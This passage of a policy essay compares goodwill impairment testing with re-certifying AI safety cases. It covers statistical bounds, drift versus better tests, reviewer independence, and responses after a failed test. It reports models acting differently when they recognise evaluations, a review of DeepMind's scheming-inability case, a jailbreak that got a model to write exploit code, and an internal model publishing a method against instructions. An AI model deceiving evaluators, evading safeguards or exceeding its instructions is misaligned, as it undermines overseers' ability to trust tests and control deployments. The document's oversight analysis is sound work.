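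If the limit is 10 per cent, the measured rate of 8 per cent is below it but the upper bound of 12.6 per cent is above it, so the developer has not shown that the system is within its limit. At the same measured rate, the developer would need about 865 tasks to bring the upper bound down to 10 per cent.

The Wilson interval is especially useful for very low scores. When a system fails every task, a simpler textbook formula gives a margin of error of zero, which wrongly implies that the system is certain never to succeed. The Wilson interval instead gives an upper bound of 7.1 per cent for no successes in 50 tasks and 1.9 per cent for none in 200.

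It also changes the earlier baseline example, in which the assistant solved 14 of 50 practice tasks and the limit was 20. Treated as a single run, 14 out of 50 has an upper bound of 41.7 per cent, or almost 21 tasks. If those 50 tasks represent a wider class of attacks, the six-task margin could be due to chance.

Comparing two years needs similar care. Suppose the system completes 16 of 200 tasks one year and 24 of a fresh 200 the next. If nothing had changed, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 18 per cent of the time, so a conventional analysis would report no significant difference. But the upper bound on the rate has risen from 12.6 to 17.2 per cent, so with a limit of 15 per cent the system would pass in the first year and fail in the second. The developer has to show that the rate is still below the limit. Finding no significant rise is not enough, particularly as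 a developer could get that result by using a very small test.

The interval accounts only for chance in the selection of tasks, and it is valid only if each task provides separate evidence, so 20 tasks repeated ten times do not count as 200. The interval also doesn't account for weak test methods. If the evaluators stop each attempt too early, the true rate could be far above the upper bound, and adding more tasks would narrow the interval without correcting the error.

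### Telling drift from a better test

By the next review, both the system and the test may have changed. If the score has risen from 8 to 19 per cent, the developer cannot tell from those two figures whether the system has become more capable or the evaluators have become better at testing it.

It can find out by running the old and new tests on both the old and current configurations, which gives four results. The figures here are invented.

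| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration approved last year | 8% | 13% |
| Current configuration | 9% | 19% |

The top row shows the effect of the better test. Last year's system scores 13 per cent on it, so the original figure of 8 per cent was too low and the system may never have met a limit of 10 per cent. The right-hand column shows a drift of 6 points on the new test.

The drift looks like only 1 point on the old test because the new system has gained an ability that the old test hardly measures. This could realistically happen, since McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models generally made better use of large computing budgets. The developer should therefore measure drift with the stronger test and use the old one mainly to check that it can reproduce last year's result. If the old configuration now scores 12 per cent on the old test instead of 8, something in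 the testing has changed without anyone recording it.

With 200 tasks for each result, a gap of 6 points could still be due to chance. The developer can use more tasks, or give both configurations the same tasks and compare the results task by task. If the current system solves 15 tasks that the old one failed and fails only three that the old one solved, the evidence of a change is much stronger than the two totals alone provide.

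The developer also has to decide what belongs to the configuration and what belongs to the test. The configuration includes any tools the developer supplies to users. An attacker would bring other tools, and these belong to the test, so the evaluators should also try last year's model with today's best public scaffolding.

All this is possible only if the developer keeps the old configuration in working order, including its weights, system prompt, filters and tools. OpenAI returned ChatGPT to the previous version of GPT-4o within about a day, so keeping a recent version available is practical. A company that builds products on someone else's model may be unable to run the old version once the supplier withdraws it, so it should ask for access to archived versions in its contract.

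A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in 2025 that models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, when they were aware they were being evaluated. If a newer model recognises the old test more easily, its score could improve while its behaviour in ordinary use stays the same or gets worse. Evaluators can reduce this problem by making test tasks resemble real ones and by checking a sample of real use while protecting users' privacy.

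### Managers' estimates when the market disagrees

These choices leave a lot of room for judgement, so it matters who makes them. Researchers have studied this for goodwill at companies whose share prices suggested a loss.

Ramanna and Watts (2012), in *Evidence on the Use of Unverifiable Estimates in Required Goodwill Impairment*, looked for American companies whose market value was below the book value of their equity at the end of two financial years in a row. They added any goodwill write-off back to book value, so that taking one would not remove a company from the sample. They found 124 cases between 2003 and 2006. In 69 per cent of them, the company wrote off no goodwill in the second year.

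The managers may have known something that investors did not. If so, we might expect them to buy their own company's shares, or the share price to recover later. Ramanna and Watts compared the companies that took no write-off with those that did, and looked at whether the managers had a personal or contractual reason to avoid one.

| Share of companies with each feature | No write-off | Write-off |
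|---|---|---|
| The company bought back more shares than it issued | 24% | 24% |
| Insiders bought more shares than they sold | 22% | 18% |
| The annual report used more words about achievement than a similar company's | 57% | 54% |
| The annual report was very hard to read | 78% | 59% |
| Debt terms probably depended on figures that include goodwill | 78% | 63% |
| The chief executive's pay probably depended on such figures | 57% | 39% |

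The first three differences are too small to distinguish from chance, as is the difference in share returns over the following year. The last three are statistically significant, although Ramanna and Watts use a fairly loose standard of 90 per cent confidence. After allowing for other factors, companies with long-serving chief executives were also less likely to take a write-off. A long-serving chief executive is more likely to have made the purchase that created the goodwill. Ramanna and Watts found no sign that concern about the share price or about losing a stock-exchange listing affected whether companies took a write-off.

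This pattern fits the idea that managers avoid losses that would hurt them, but the study cannot prove it. Only about 38 companies took a write-off, which makes real differences hard to detect. The test of share buying could miss confident managers, because their purchases could push up the share price and remove the company from the sample. Other accounting rules can also leave a company's book value above its market value even when its goodwill has lost no value. Companies with a bonus scheme or strict debt terms may also differ from others in ways the researchers did not measure.

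In a working paper whose abstract appears in Alpha Architect's *Have Goodwill Accounting Gone Bad?* (2011), Kevin Li and Richard Sloan found that companies wrote off goodwill at least two years after their operating performance and share returns had begun to deteriorate. When they published the study in 2017, they again concluded that write-offs came too late under the impairment-only rules that the Financial Accounting Standards Board had issued in 2001. Their comparison with the earlier rules can show that companies became slower to record losses after bad news, but it is weaker evidence about why, because an honest manager may also wait to see whether a bad year is temporary.

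### Evidence that companies do respond

Potepa and Thomas (2023), in *Goodwill impairment after M&A*, allowed for that kind of waiting. They followed 893 large acquisitions for up to ten years and built a statistical model of when companies take write-offs. The model flagged 349 acquisitions as likely to need one. Only 15 per cent of these had a write-off in the first year they were flagged. By the third year, 35 per cent had one, and another 30 per cent had recovered enough for the model to stop predicting one. Another 15 per cent had been flagged for three years without a write-off, and the rest had mixed signals.

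The researchers add the 35 and the 30 per cent together and conclude that compliance is high. They acknowledge that their model learns from what companies usually do, so if every company waited too long, it would classify the usual delay as correct. They therefore checked the results against outside evidence. The US securities regulator was more likely to question companies about goodwill if they were in the group that should have taken a write-off, and the likelihood rose the longer they waited.

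The most favourable evidence comes from a much larger sample. Beatty, Liao and Weber (2025), in *How Good is Goodwill Accounting?*, examined 15,713 company-years between 2011 and 2020. They paid special attention to companies with a single reporting unit, where the stock market values the whole unit directly and managers cannot move goodwill to a unit with more headroom. These companies recorded a goodwill impairment in 30.71 per cent of cases when book value exceeded market value, compared with 4.80 per cent when it did not.

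Write-offs were about six times as common when market value indicated a loss. Beatty and colleagues also looked at companies with several reporting units inside one business segment. If managers used the extra units to hide losses, these companies should have recorded write-offs less often when book value exceeded market value. Their write-off rate was 32.13 per cent, slightly higher than for companies with one unit.

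The two sides of this debate disagree less about the facts than their conclusions suggest. Of the single-unit companies whose book value exceeded their market value, 30.71 per cent recorded a loss and 69.29 per cent did not. The second figure is almost exactly the share that Ramanna and Watts found, although their companies had been in that position for two years running. Beatty and colleagues show that write-offs respond to market values, but their comparison cannot show how many of the companies that recorded no loss should have done so. Some may have had good reasons not to. For instance, a buyer will often pay more than the market price to gain control of a company, and American rules let managers take this into account. The researchers draw no conclusions about cause.

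Together the studies suggest that managers usually respond to bad news but often do so late, and that pay and debt terms may explain some of the delay. A regulator could not count on AI developers to respond even this reliably. Researchers could identify doubtful cases because stock markets value companies every day, independently of managers' own estimates. No outside body publishes a daily estimate of the risk from a particular AI system. If the developer does all the measuring, the regulator may be unable to tell a late or optimistic result from an accurate one.

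### What an outside reviewer needs

The American companies in these studies already had outside auditors, so appointing a reviewer would not be enough to solve the problem. Ramanna and Watts explain that goodwill is hard to audit because its value depends partly on what managers will do in future, and managers can blame the economy if a forecast turns out to be wrong. Part of a safeguards argument has the same weakness, because it relies on the developer's promise to maintain its filters and respond quickly to new attacks.

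For the rest of the safety case, someone reviewing an AI system has an advantage over an auditor because they can run the model, whereas an auditor cannot observe next year's sales. The reviewer should therefore run separate tests, which also supply the second figure that the rule on less favourable results requires. A reviewer who only reads the developer's report can find faults in the argument but cannot discover an ability that the developer's tests missed.

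To produce that result, the reviewer needs access to:

- **The deployed system and its parts.** The reviewer should be able to test the exact configuration in use, with safeguards on and off, and to fine-tune the model if users or thieves could do so.
- **The old configuration.** Without it, the reviewer cannot separate drift from a better test.
- **Enough time and computing.** A reviewer with a small token budget may repeat the developer's underestimate. The 30 days that Anthropic allows for comments on a Risk Report may be enough to examine an argument but leave little time to design new tests.
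- **All test records.** These should include failed, interrupted and unpublished runs, so that the reviewer can see whether the developer reported only its best results.
- **Records of real use.** Updates, incidents, successful attacks and changes in permissions show whether the tests still resemble the deployment. The reviewer can work with samples from which the developer has removed personal details.

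The reviewer should choose some of the tasks without telling the developer in advance. Otherwise the developer could train the model to do well on the test, or tune its filters to those particular requests. If the developer worries about secrets or security, the reviewer can work on the developer's premises.

The goodwill studies also suggest how to make the review independent. The link with managers' pay is a reason not to give launch bonuses to anyone who measures the product's risks, including the developer's own testers. The link with long-serving chief executives is a reason to have someone other than the original decision-maker judge whether the approval still holds, since the person who gave it would have to admit a mistake to withdraw it.

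Managers have a strong reason not to find an impairment when a write-off could put their company in breach of its loans. A failed safety test may cost an AI developer far more, so the person who produces the score should not also be responsible for the revenue that a failure would lose.

A reviewer whom the developer chooses, pays and can dismiss has a reason to avoid reporting bad news. A regulator could instead appoint the reviewer for a fixed term and pay them from a levy on all developers. It could also bar reviewers from selling the developer other services and from reviewing any safety case they helped write. The reviewer should be free to publish the conclusion without the developer's approval, except for details that would help an attacker.

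Independence has a drawback, because the people who know a system best usually work for the company that built it. An outside team may misunderstand a tool or use it clumsily, and so give the system a misleadingly low score. The developer's engineers should therefore help the reviewer get the most out of the system, and the reviewer should record what help they gave.

A developer that can withdraw a reviewer's access to the system after a critical report can pressure the reviewer in much the same way as a client that can dismiss its auditor. The regulator should make access a condition of approval. If the developer refuses access, the system should not pass the review.

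## Why a test that records only losses misses rising capability

Impairment tests are designed to record falls in the value of goodwill but not rises. Even an accurate measurement by an independent reviewer is of limited use under such a rule, which discards half of the possible results. Accountants have good reasons for the rule, but those reasons concern value, and a safety case has no obvious equivalent of value.

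### The case for recording only losses

The practice is much older than goodwill accounting. Basu (2009), in *Conservatism Research*, cites a loss that a bookkeeper recorded in 1406 because the price of some goods had fallen, and a French text of 1675 that told merchants to mark down stock that was deteriorating or going out of style. In 1906 an English court held that a balance sheet should show that a company's position is "at least as good as there stated", but did not have to show that it might be better.

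Accountants call this conservatism. Watts (2003), in *Conservatism in accounting part I*, defines it as requiring stronger verification for profits than for losses, and gives the traditional extreme version as "anticipate no profit, but anticipate all losses". Basu (1997), in *The conservatism principle and the asymmetric timeliness of earnings*, measured it by treating positive share returns as good news and negative returns as bad news. Reported earnings were two to six times as sensitive to negative returns as to positive ones, so bad news reached the accounts faster.

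The argument for conservatism can be put as three premises:

1. An overstated asset misleads investors and lenders, who may pay or lend too much.
2. Managers have reason to overstate, because their pay and their company's loans may depend on the figures.
3. Leaving out a gain makes a company look worse than it is, which is the safer mistake.

If all three are true, a company should record losses promptly and wait for firm proof of gains, such as a sale. The companion paper, *Conservatism in Accounting Part II*, finds support for four explanations of the practice: contracts, shareholder lawsuits, taxes and the politics of accounting regulation.

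An experiment by Chakravarthy and Shields (2020), in *The Conservatism Principle and Asymmetric Preferences Over Reporting Errors*, suggests that the argument depends largely on the second premise. They put participants in groups of six "reporters" and six "users" for ten rounds. In each round, a reporter with private information about an uncertain outcome sent a report to a user, who then chose an action. The user earned most when the action matched the outcome, and lost the same amount for being too high as for being too low. Before each round, the users saw every reporter's past errors and ranked the reporters they wanted to work with.

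In one version of the experiment, the reporters also earned most when the action matched the outcome. In the other, they earned most when the user's action was too high, so they had a reason to exaggerate. After controlling for each reporter's accuracy and consistency, the researchers found that users penalised overstatement more than understatement only in this second version. Overstatement did not reduce users' earnings more than understatement did, so Chakravarthy and Shields think users were reacting to the reporters' motives. The setting was abstract and the evidence is indirect, but it fits the idea that conservatism protects people from reporters who gain from one kind of error.

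An AI developer also gains from errors that make its system look safer than it is. In an inability argument, these errors understate what the system can do. The first two premises therefore apply to AI with little change, except that a regulator should be most suspicious of low scores.

### The objection that conservatism biases the accounts

The IASB is one of the main critics of conservatism as a general principle. It removed "prudence" from its general principles in 2010 because it thought the idea conflicted with neutrality. It restored the word in 2018, but defined it as caution in both directions. Disclosure Hub's *The IASB’s conceptual framework* (2018) reproduces the new wording, under which prudence "does not imply a need for asymmetry".

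The board's main objection, set out in the IFRS Foundation's *Conceptual Framework*, is that a company that understates its assets in one year often overstates its performance in a later one. Suppose an overcautious company writes a machine down from 100 to 60 and sells it the next year for 100. It reports a profit of 40 in the second year, although it has only corrected a mistake. In his history, Basu replies that this criticism applies to accountants who understate assets regardless of the news. Responding faster to bad news than to good is a different practice, and he thinks confusing the two has muddled the debate.

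Supporters of asymmetry told the board that investors care more about losses than gains, and that leaving out gains limits dividends and managers' pay. The board rejected asymmetry as a general rule but kept impairment tests. It considers a one-way test neutral as long as nobody chose it to make the figures look better or worse. *Conservatism as a Defining Principle for Accounting* goes further than the board and argues for building reports to investors around conservatism.

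Conservatism can also make warnings less reliable. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Managers’ Ability to Gather Information Can Affect the Value of Conservative Accounting* (2020) models a company that breaks a condition of its loan. If the accounts are conservative, the breach is more likely to be a false alarm. The manager then has more reason to look for favourable evidence and a better chance of finding it, so lenders waive more breaches. This prediction is theoretical, but a regulator that treated every doubtful safety result as a failure might also get into the habit of waiving failures.

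Both sides of the accounting debate accept that an unrecorded gain makes a company look worse than it is, at least for a time. But a safety case that leaves out a gain in capability can understate the system's risk. Whether the third premise holds therefore depends on what "value" means for an AI system, which could be its usefulness, the strength of the evidence for its safety, or its margin below a risk limit.

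### If value means usefulness

The closest equivalent to an asset's value is an AI system's usefulness, because a company values an asset for what it can earn. Suppose a programming assistant completes 40 per cent of its customers' tasks when the decision-maker approves it and 60 per cent a year later. Under an impairment test, it has gained value, so it passes and the developer records nothing. But if it improved partly by getting better at finding faults in programs, it may also be better at finding weaknesses to attack. In that case the third premise fails completely, because the danger comes from the gain that the developer didn't record.

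In paragraph 111 of IAS 36, the IASB lists favourable signs that a company uses to judge whether a loss it recorded earlier has shrunk or disappeared. A developer could use these signs as warnings. The left-hand column of the table paraphrases the list, and the right-hand column gives proposed equivalents for a system with an inability argument.

| Good news about an asset | Warning sign for an inability argument |
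|---|---|
| Its value has visibly risen by a significant amount | Customers pay much more for the system, or outside testers get much more out of it |
| Technology, markets, the economy or the law have changed in the company's favour, or soon will | New public tools work with the model, or computing becomes cheaper |
| Interest rates have fallen enough to raise its value in use materially | No close equivalent |
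| The company uses it more or in a better way, for instance after spending money to improve it | The developer fine-tunes the model, adds tools or widens its permissions |
| Internal reports show that it performs better than expected | The model does better on hard tasks than the developer predicted |

The IASB notes that the signs that an asset may have regained value mainly mirror the signs of a loss. But a company has to look for signs of recovery only if it has already recorded a loss on the asset, and never for goodwill. Under the same rule, a developer whose system had never failed a test would have no duty to look for signs that the system had become more capable.

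For a safeguards argument, some of the signs are good news. Money spent on a better filter should reduce the risk, but a more capable model behind the same filter can increase it. If one harmful request in a hundred still succeeds, but each success now gives an attacker twice as much help, the expected harm has doubled even though the filter works as well as before.

### Capabilities that the developer wants to add

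A review of a real safety case raises the same problem. Google DeepMind published a case in 2025 that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. The case has two parts:

- A model would need two abilities to cause severe harm in this way. One is stealth at the level of the most skilled humans. The other is situational awareness, which is an understanding of what it is and of its circumstances, such as whether it is in a test.
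- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities, judging by its results on test tasks that stood in for the real thing.

Stephen Barrett, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues reviewed this case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). Their team of six worked on it for about one day a week over three months, with little contact with the company. They found it more explicit about its argument and weaknesses than most published justifications for releasing a frontier model. They also found important gaps, which they think reflect the state of the field. They could not tell whether the company had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research.

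One gap in the safety case is how long it will stay valid. Situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth make an AI product more useful. For example, an assistant that understands its own situation can probably make better use of its tools. Barrett and colleagues therefore object that the company will be trying to build in many of the abilities that would weaken its safety case. They recommend that the case include an argument about what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

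According to the review, Google DeepMind takes a different approach to the time between tests in its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a public summary of the model and its tests. If a model stays below an alert threshold, the company assumes that models it develops before the next regular test will also stay below the dangerous level. This assumption is reasonable only if capability rises slowly enough between tests. An observation that would invalidate the safety case offers more protection because it can end the developer's reliance on the old result before the next test is due.

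A pass can easily hide a change in a case with this structure. Suppose the model improves until it clearly has situational awareness. The top claim still holds as long as the model lacks stealth, so a one-way test of that claim finds no loss. But the case now has only one possible ground instead of two. In impairment testing, a healthy business can similarly hide a failing one in the same unit. To avoid missing the change, the developer could state in advance how many of the awareness tasks the model would have to solve before that part of the argument lapsed.

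The safety case covers "internal deployment", but Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether this meant a few teams or all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees. If it meant all of Google, the company could give the model to far more people, with access to far more important systems, and the safety case would still cover it.

The reviewers also doubt that severe harm requires so much stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone, without any deception. Their other example, a 2012 software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million, is weaker because the loss is well below the $1 billion in their own definition of severe harm. Still, the CrowdStrike case shows that ordinary access and a failure of ordinary checks can do great damage.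 A developer that tracked only stealth and situational awareness might therefore miss the most important change.

### If value means strength of evidence

A safety case can also become weaker while every score stays the same. Barrett and colleagues asked whether each piece of evidence would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. Google DeepMind's tests moderately supported the claim that the model did not reliably show the two abilities on the tested tasks. They only weakly supported the claim the safety case needs, that the model lacked the abilities in real use.

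The reviewers decided against reporting numbers because the probabilities would be highly subjective. Some invented ones can still show how the same score comes to mean less. Suppose that an evaluator initially thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack a dangerous ability. A model without the ability would get a low score 95 per cent of the time, and a model with it only 10 per cent of the time. After a low score, the chance that the model lacks the ability is:

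0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.10) = 90 per cent

A year later, models have become better at recognising tests. The evaluator now thinks that a model with the ability would hold back often enough to get a low score 60 per cent of the time. The current model gets exactly the same low score as last year's, but the calculation gives a different answer:

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.60) = 61 per cent

The chance that the developer is relying on a false claim has risen from about one in ten to almost four in ten, but an accountant who compared the two scores would find no difference.

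*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) builds on the Google DeepMind case and lists unresolved objections to it. One is that a model with situational awareness could recognise a test and change its behaviour. The paper rates this as a high concern for the inability argument and as irrelevant to the control arguments, which rely on safeguards. Another objection, which applies even if the model does not change, is that the human results used for comparison were noisy, and on two of five tasks the comparison could be reversed.

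According to the same paper, there is a strong case for dropping the inability argument, because its version of the safety case relies mainly on control and other safeguards. Dropping it may be the right response to rising capability, but a record of only passes and failures would also miss this change. A system could pass one year because it was unable to do harm and the next because its safeguards would stop it. The record would show two passes, even though the system's safety now depended on safeguards that people may be trying to defeat.

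A test that records only losses could in principle register a weakening of the evidence, since that is a loss. But the reviewer would first have to re-estimate the strength of the evidence each year by asking what a model with the dangerous ability would now score. Rerunning last year's tests does not do this. Feakins and colleagues make a similar demand when they describe safety cases as dynamic documents and object to turning them into fixed standards.

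### If value means the safety margin

The strongest defence of the accounting model is that these problems come from testing the wrong thing. A regulator should test an AI system's safety margin, not its worth. When the assistant in the baseline example goes from 14 tasks to 18, against a limit of 20, its margin shrinks from 6 to 2, so the rise in capability counts as a loss.

With this change, an improvement in the product no longer counts as an improvement in safety, and the same test works for both inability and safeguards arguments. The third premise also holds, because a developer who fails to record an increase in the margin makes the system look less safe than it is, which errs on the side of caution.

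A regulator that compared each result only with the limit would record no change until the margin was gone. Scores of 14, 18 and 19 would all be passes. Impairment testing has the same weakness, since a unit passes however thin its headroom. The IASB partly addresses this with a disclosure rule for units that hold a significant share of a company's goodwill. If a reasonably possible change in a key assumption would eliminate the unit's headroom, the company must publish the headroom and how far the assumption would have to move to eliminate it. A developer could disclose thin margins in the same way.

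A stricter regulator could treat the margin at approval as the carrying amount and record any fall below it. The drop from 6 to 2 would then count immediately as a loss of 4. This rule would still miss a loss that follows a gain.

Suppose a safety case allows at most 20 per cent of harmful requests to succeed. At approval, 15 per cent succeed, so the margin is 5 points. The developer then adds a filter, and by the first yearly test the success rate has fallen to 5 per cent. Over the following year, attackers learn to get round the filter, and the rate rises to 14 per cent.

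| | Success rate | Measured margin | Recorded margin | Result | Change since last test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 15% | 5 | 5 | Accepted | – |
| First yearly test | 5% | 15 | 5 | Pass | +10 |
| Second yearly test | 14% | 6 | 5 | Pass | −9 |

The system passes the second test under either version because 6 is above both zero and the recorded 5. But it has just lost 9 points and nine-tenths of the filter's benefit. Another loss of 9 points would put it 3 points over the limit.

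The missing entry also affects the date of the next test. Someone who saw only the recorded margin of 5 and the latest result of 6 would conclude that the system had become slightly safer in two years and that yearly testing was enough. At the actual rate of 9 points a year, the remaining 6 points would be gone in eight months, and the system would be over its limit for about four months before the next yearly test.

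Accountants accept that gains can hide later losses. In its reasons for *IAS 36 Impairment of Assets* (2004), the IASB says that the goodwill a company builds up after a purchase will always shield the goodwill it bought. Both contribute to the same cash flows, so nobody can measure them separately. The board concluded that the test could at best ensure that the company would recover the carrying amount from both kinds of goodwill together.

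How a value reached its present level also makes no difference. Basu notes that accountants usually compare values at the end of the period, and he knows of no standard under which a write-down depends on whether the price fell steadily or all at once. This makes sense for a company that pays 500 for a business whose value rises to 900 and then falls to 510, because its owners still have what they paid for. But in a safety case, a sharp fall matters even if the system ends the year where it began, because it may be the first sign of an attack that is still spreading.

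An AI developer also has less excuse than a company for not separating the old from the new, because it can switch off the new filter and repeat the test. If 15 per cent of harmful requests succeed without the filter and 14 per cent succeed with it, the filter now stops only one in 15 of the requests that would otherwise get through, compared with two in three at first.

The regulator can require the developer to record the margin of 15 points without letting it use the extra 10, for example to loosen another safeguard. A defender of the accounting rule might worry that recording the margin would make the developer complacent. This kind of worry is justified in accounts, because a recorded gain adds to profit or net assets, and managers may use it to support larger dividends or bonuses. Much of the case for leaving gains out depends on these consequences, which an entry in a safety record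 need not have.

Two weaknesses remain even if the developer records every change in the margin. First, a margin exists only where a claim has a measurable limit, and Lee and colleagues warn that the thresholds people use for AI are often incomplete, overlapping or dependent on context. Second, the test may give the wrong margin. If a model holds back when it recognises a test, the developer could record a margin of 6 when the true margin is already below zero.

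Some developers have promised to respond to how fast capability rises as well as to its level. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one framework that lets the company test more often or adjust its alert thresholds "if the rate of progress suggests our safety buffer is no longer adequate". The assessment calls for more detail on how the developer forecasts the improvements that this buffer has to cover. In the filter example, the developer would need all three measured margins (5, 15 and 6) to keep such a promise, because the recorded figure stays at 5.

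## What to do after a failed test, and when approval can be restored

When a unit fails an impairment test, the company has to record the whole loss immediately, rather than spread it over several years or wait to see whether business improves. But the IASB does not require the company to run the unit any differently. A factory can go on making the same goods with the same machines, and the write-down matters only because investors and lenders may act on it.

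After a failed test, the developer has to change who can use the system or what it can do. In a safety case, lowering the system's rating protects nobody if its permissions stay the same, because an attacker who could already get help from the system still can.

A write-down also makes the next test easier. Once a company has written a unit down from 1,000 to 850, a recoverable amount of 850 is enough to pass the following year. A developer could similarly raise the limit it had just exceeded, say from 20 practice tasks to 25. A regulator should forbid this, because a safety limit expresses how much risk is acceptable, and a failed test is no reason to accept more. A write-down, by contrast, corrects an estimate of value that proved too high.

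### Which part takes the loss

A company charges the loss to goodwill first and then to the unit's other assets in proportion to their carrying amounts. The IASB's published reasons come partly from its predecessor, which thought companies should first write down the assets with the most subjective values. The predecessor had also planned for companies to write down brand names and similar assets next, but dropped the idea after commenters objected that many intangible assets are not like goodwill.

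It also rejected a proposal to charge the loss first to any obviously damaged asset. If a company can value that asset separately, it should test the asset separately. Otherwise, the company has no basis for saying that the asset caused the loss. The standard calls the division among the remaining assets "arbitrary".

An AI developer can usually do better than a proportional write-down because it can test the parts of a system one at a time. If a filter has failed, the developer should restrict whatever depended on it. Cutting every customer's usage by a tenth would spread the restriction proportionally, but attackers could still get past the failed filter.

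The reasoning behind charging goodwill first is more useful when nobody can find the cause of a failure. The developer could then start by suspending the permissions with the weakest evidence. If only expert judgement supports letting an agent act without approval, the developer should suspend that permission before functions it has tested thoroughly.

### Graded responses

The table sets out five responses, roughly from the mildest to the most severe. A developer can combine them.

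| Response | What speaks for it | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower access | Trusted users keep the system | The developer must be able to tell users apart, and trusted users can lose control of their accounts |
| Fewer tools or permissions | It closes a route to harm whatever the model can do | Customers may connect tools of their own |
| Added safeguards | Most users lose little | They take time to build, block some harmless requests and may miss the next attack |
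| Return to an earlier version | It is quick, and the developer already has evidence about that version | New outside techniques may work on the old version too |
| Withdrawal | It stops use of the developer's service even if nobody knows the cause | Harmless users lose the most, and some may move to a less safe system |

Developers have used most of these. OpenAI returned ChatGPT to an earlier version of GPT-4o within about a day. After some of its models broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems during testing, OpenAI stopped some research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access, according to *OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models due to cyberattack risks*. It soon restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then checked each research workload. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic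 have also begun releasing some models to selected partners first. This makes it easier to restrict a model later, because fewer people depend on it.

The right response depends on why the test failed. If an update made the model more capable, the developer can undo it. If the cause was better public scaffolding, the earlier version has probably become more capable too. Adding a filter may then reduce the risk, but the inability argument has still failed, and the developer needs a safeguards argument with its own evidence.

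A developer that has released a model's weights can no longer use most of these responses. People who have downloaded the model can run it on their own computers, where the developer controls neither the accounts nor the filters, and they can fine-tune it so that it no longer refuses requests. The developer can take down the download page and revoke the licence, but a criminal will ignore the licence and can pass copies on. After a failed test, the developer can warn the public but cannot restrict the copies already in circulation. The decision-maker should therefore demand a much larger margin before release.

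### The withdrawal and return of Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later the company withdrew both.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

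Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, arguing that a narrow flaw should not force the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" and that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases across the industry. It later reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities.

Officials saw more danger, and several had worried that Mythos could exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic suspends latest AI models after US blocks access to foreigners* (2026). David Sacks, a senior adviser to the president, accused Anthropic of refusing to fix the flaw and said it had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety", according to The Hacker News' *US orders Anthropic to suspend Fable 5* (2026).

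On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99 per cent of cases. An older model, Opus 4.8, answers blocked requests instead.

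The repair inconvenienced ordinary users. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier flags more harmless coding requests, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports complaints that the model also refused basic biology questions.

The government acted on outside researchers' findings rather than a scheduled test, but the episode still shows what can follow a failure. Anthropic had to cut off all users because it could not separate those covered by the order from the rest. A regulator could require each developer to show, before approval, that it can carry out every response its safety case relies on.

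The dispute also shows how hard it is to match a response to a failure when the test gives only a pass or a fail. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on four questions:

- How much further does it take an attacker than existing tools do?
- How many different harmful tasks does it work for?
- How much skill and effort does an attack require?
- How easily can someone find or obtain the technique?

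A regulator could use such scores to choose between remedies such as a new filter and full withdrawal. It should be careful with the first question, which measures added risk rather than total risk.

For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to begin temporary measures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. This resembles recording a loss immediately, except that slow confirmation delays the response. It would be safer to restrict the system when the test fails and lift the restriction if the failure turns out to be a mistake.

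### Harm that continues after withdrawal

An impairment loss cannot reduce an asset's carrying amount below zero. Suppose a machine with a carrying amount of 50 has become worthless and will cost 30 to remove. The company writes off the 50 and records the other 30 as a liability only if another accounting standard requires it.

The IASB's example of such a liability is a mine owner's legal duty to restore the site when mining ends. The mine has a carrying amount of 1,000, and the owner recorded the restoration cost of 500 as soon as it had removed the ground covering the ore. If the mine became worthless, the owner would write off the 1,000 and still owe the 500.

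An AI system's approval can fall no further than withdrawal, but harm can continue afterward. Attackers keep what they have learned, and closing the service does not undo users' injuries. OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026) reports that OpenAI was retiring GPT-4o while facing eight lawsuits alleging that the model's overly affirming answers had contributed to suicides and mental health crises.

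OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a smaller example. An internal model posted a new training method on a public website, against its instructions. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but several people had already seen and used the method.

Re-certification therefore needs something like the accountants' separate standard for liabilities. After withdrawing the system, the developer should still have to warn those affected, help repair the damage and pay compensation. As with the mine, a regulator could require the developer to set money aside or buy insurance when the risk arises, because a company that has just lost its main product may be unable to pay.

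### When accountants allow a recovery

A company may never reverse an impairment loss on goodwill under either international or American rules. The IASB reasons that any later rise probably comes from new goodwill that the company has built up itself, which it may not record. An earlier version of IAS 36 required a reversal if an exceptional outside event had caused the loss and later events had undone its effect. The IASB removed this exception in 2004 because a company could seldom, if ever, show that the original goodwill had recovered.

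For other assets, however, international rules require a company to reverse an earlier loss if the estimates behind the asset's recoverable amount have changed for the better, but only up to the carrying amount the asset would have had without the loss.

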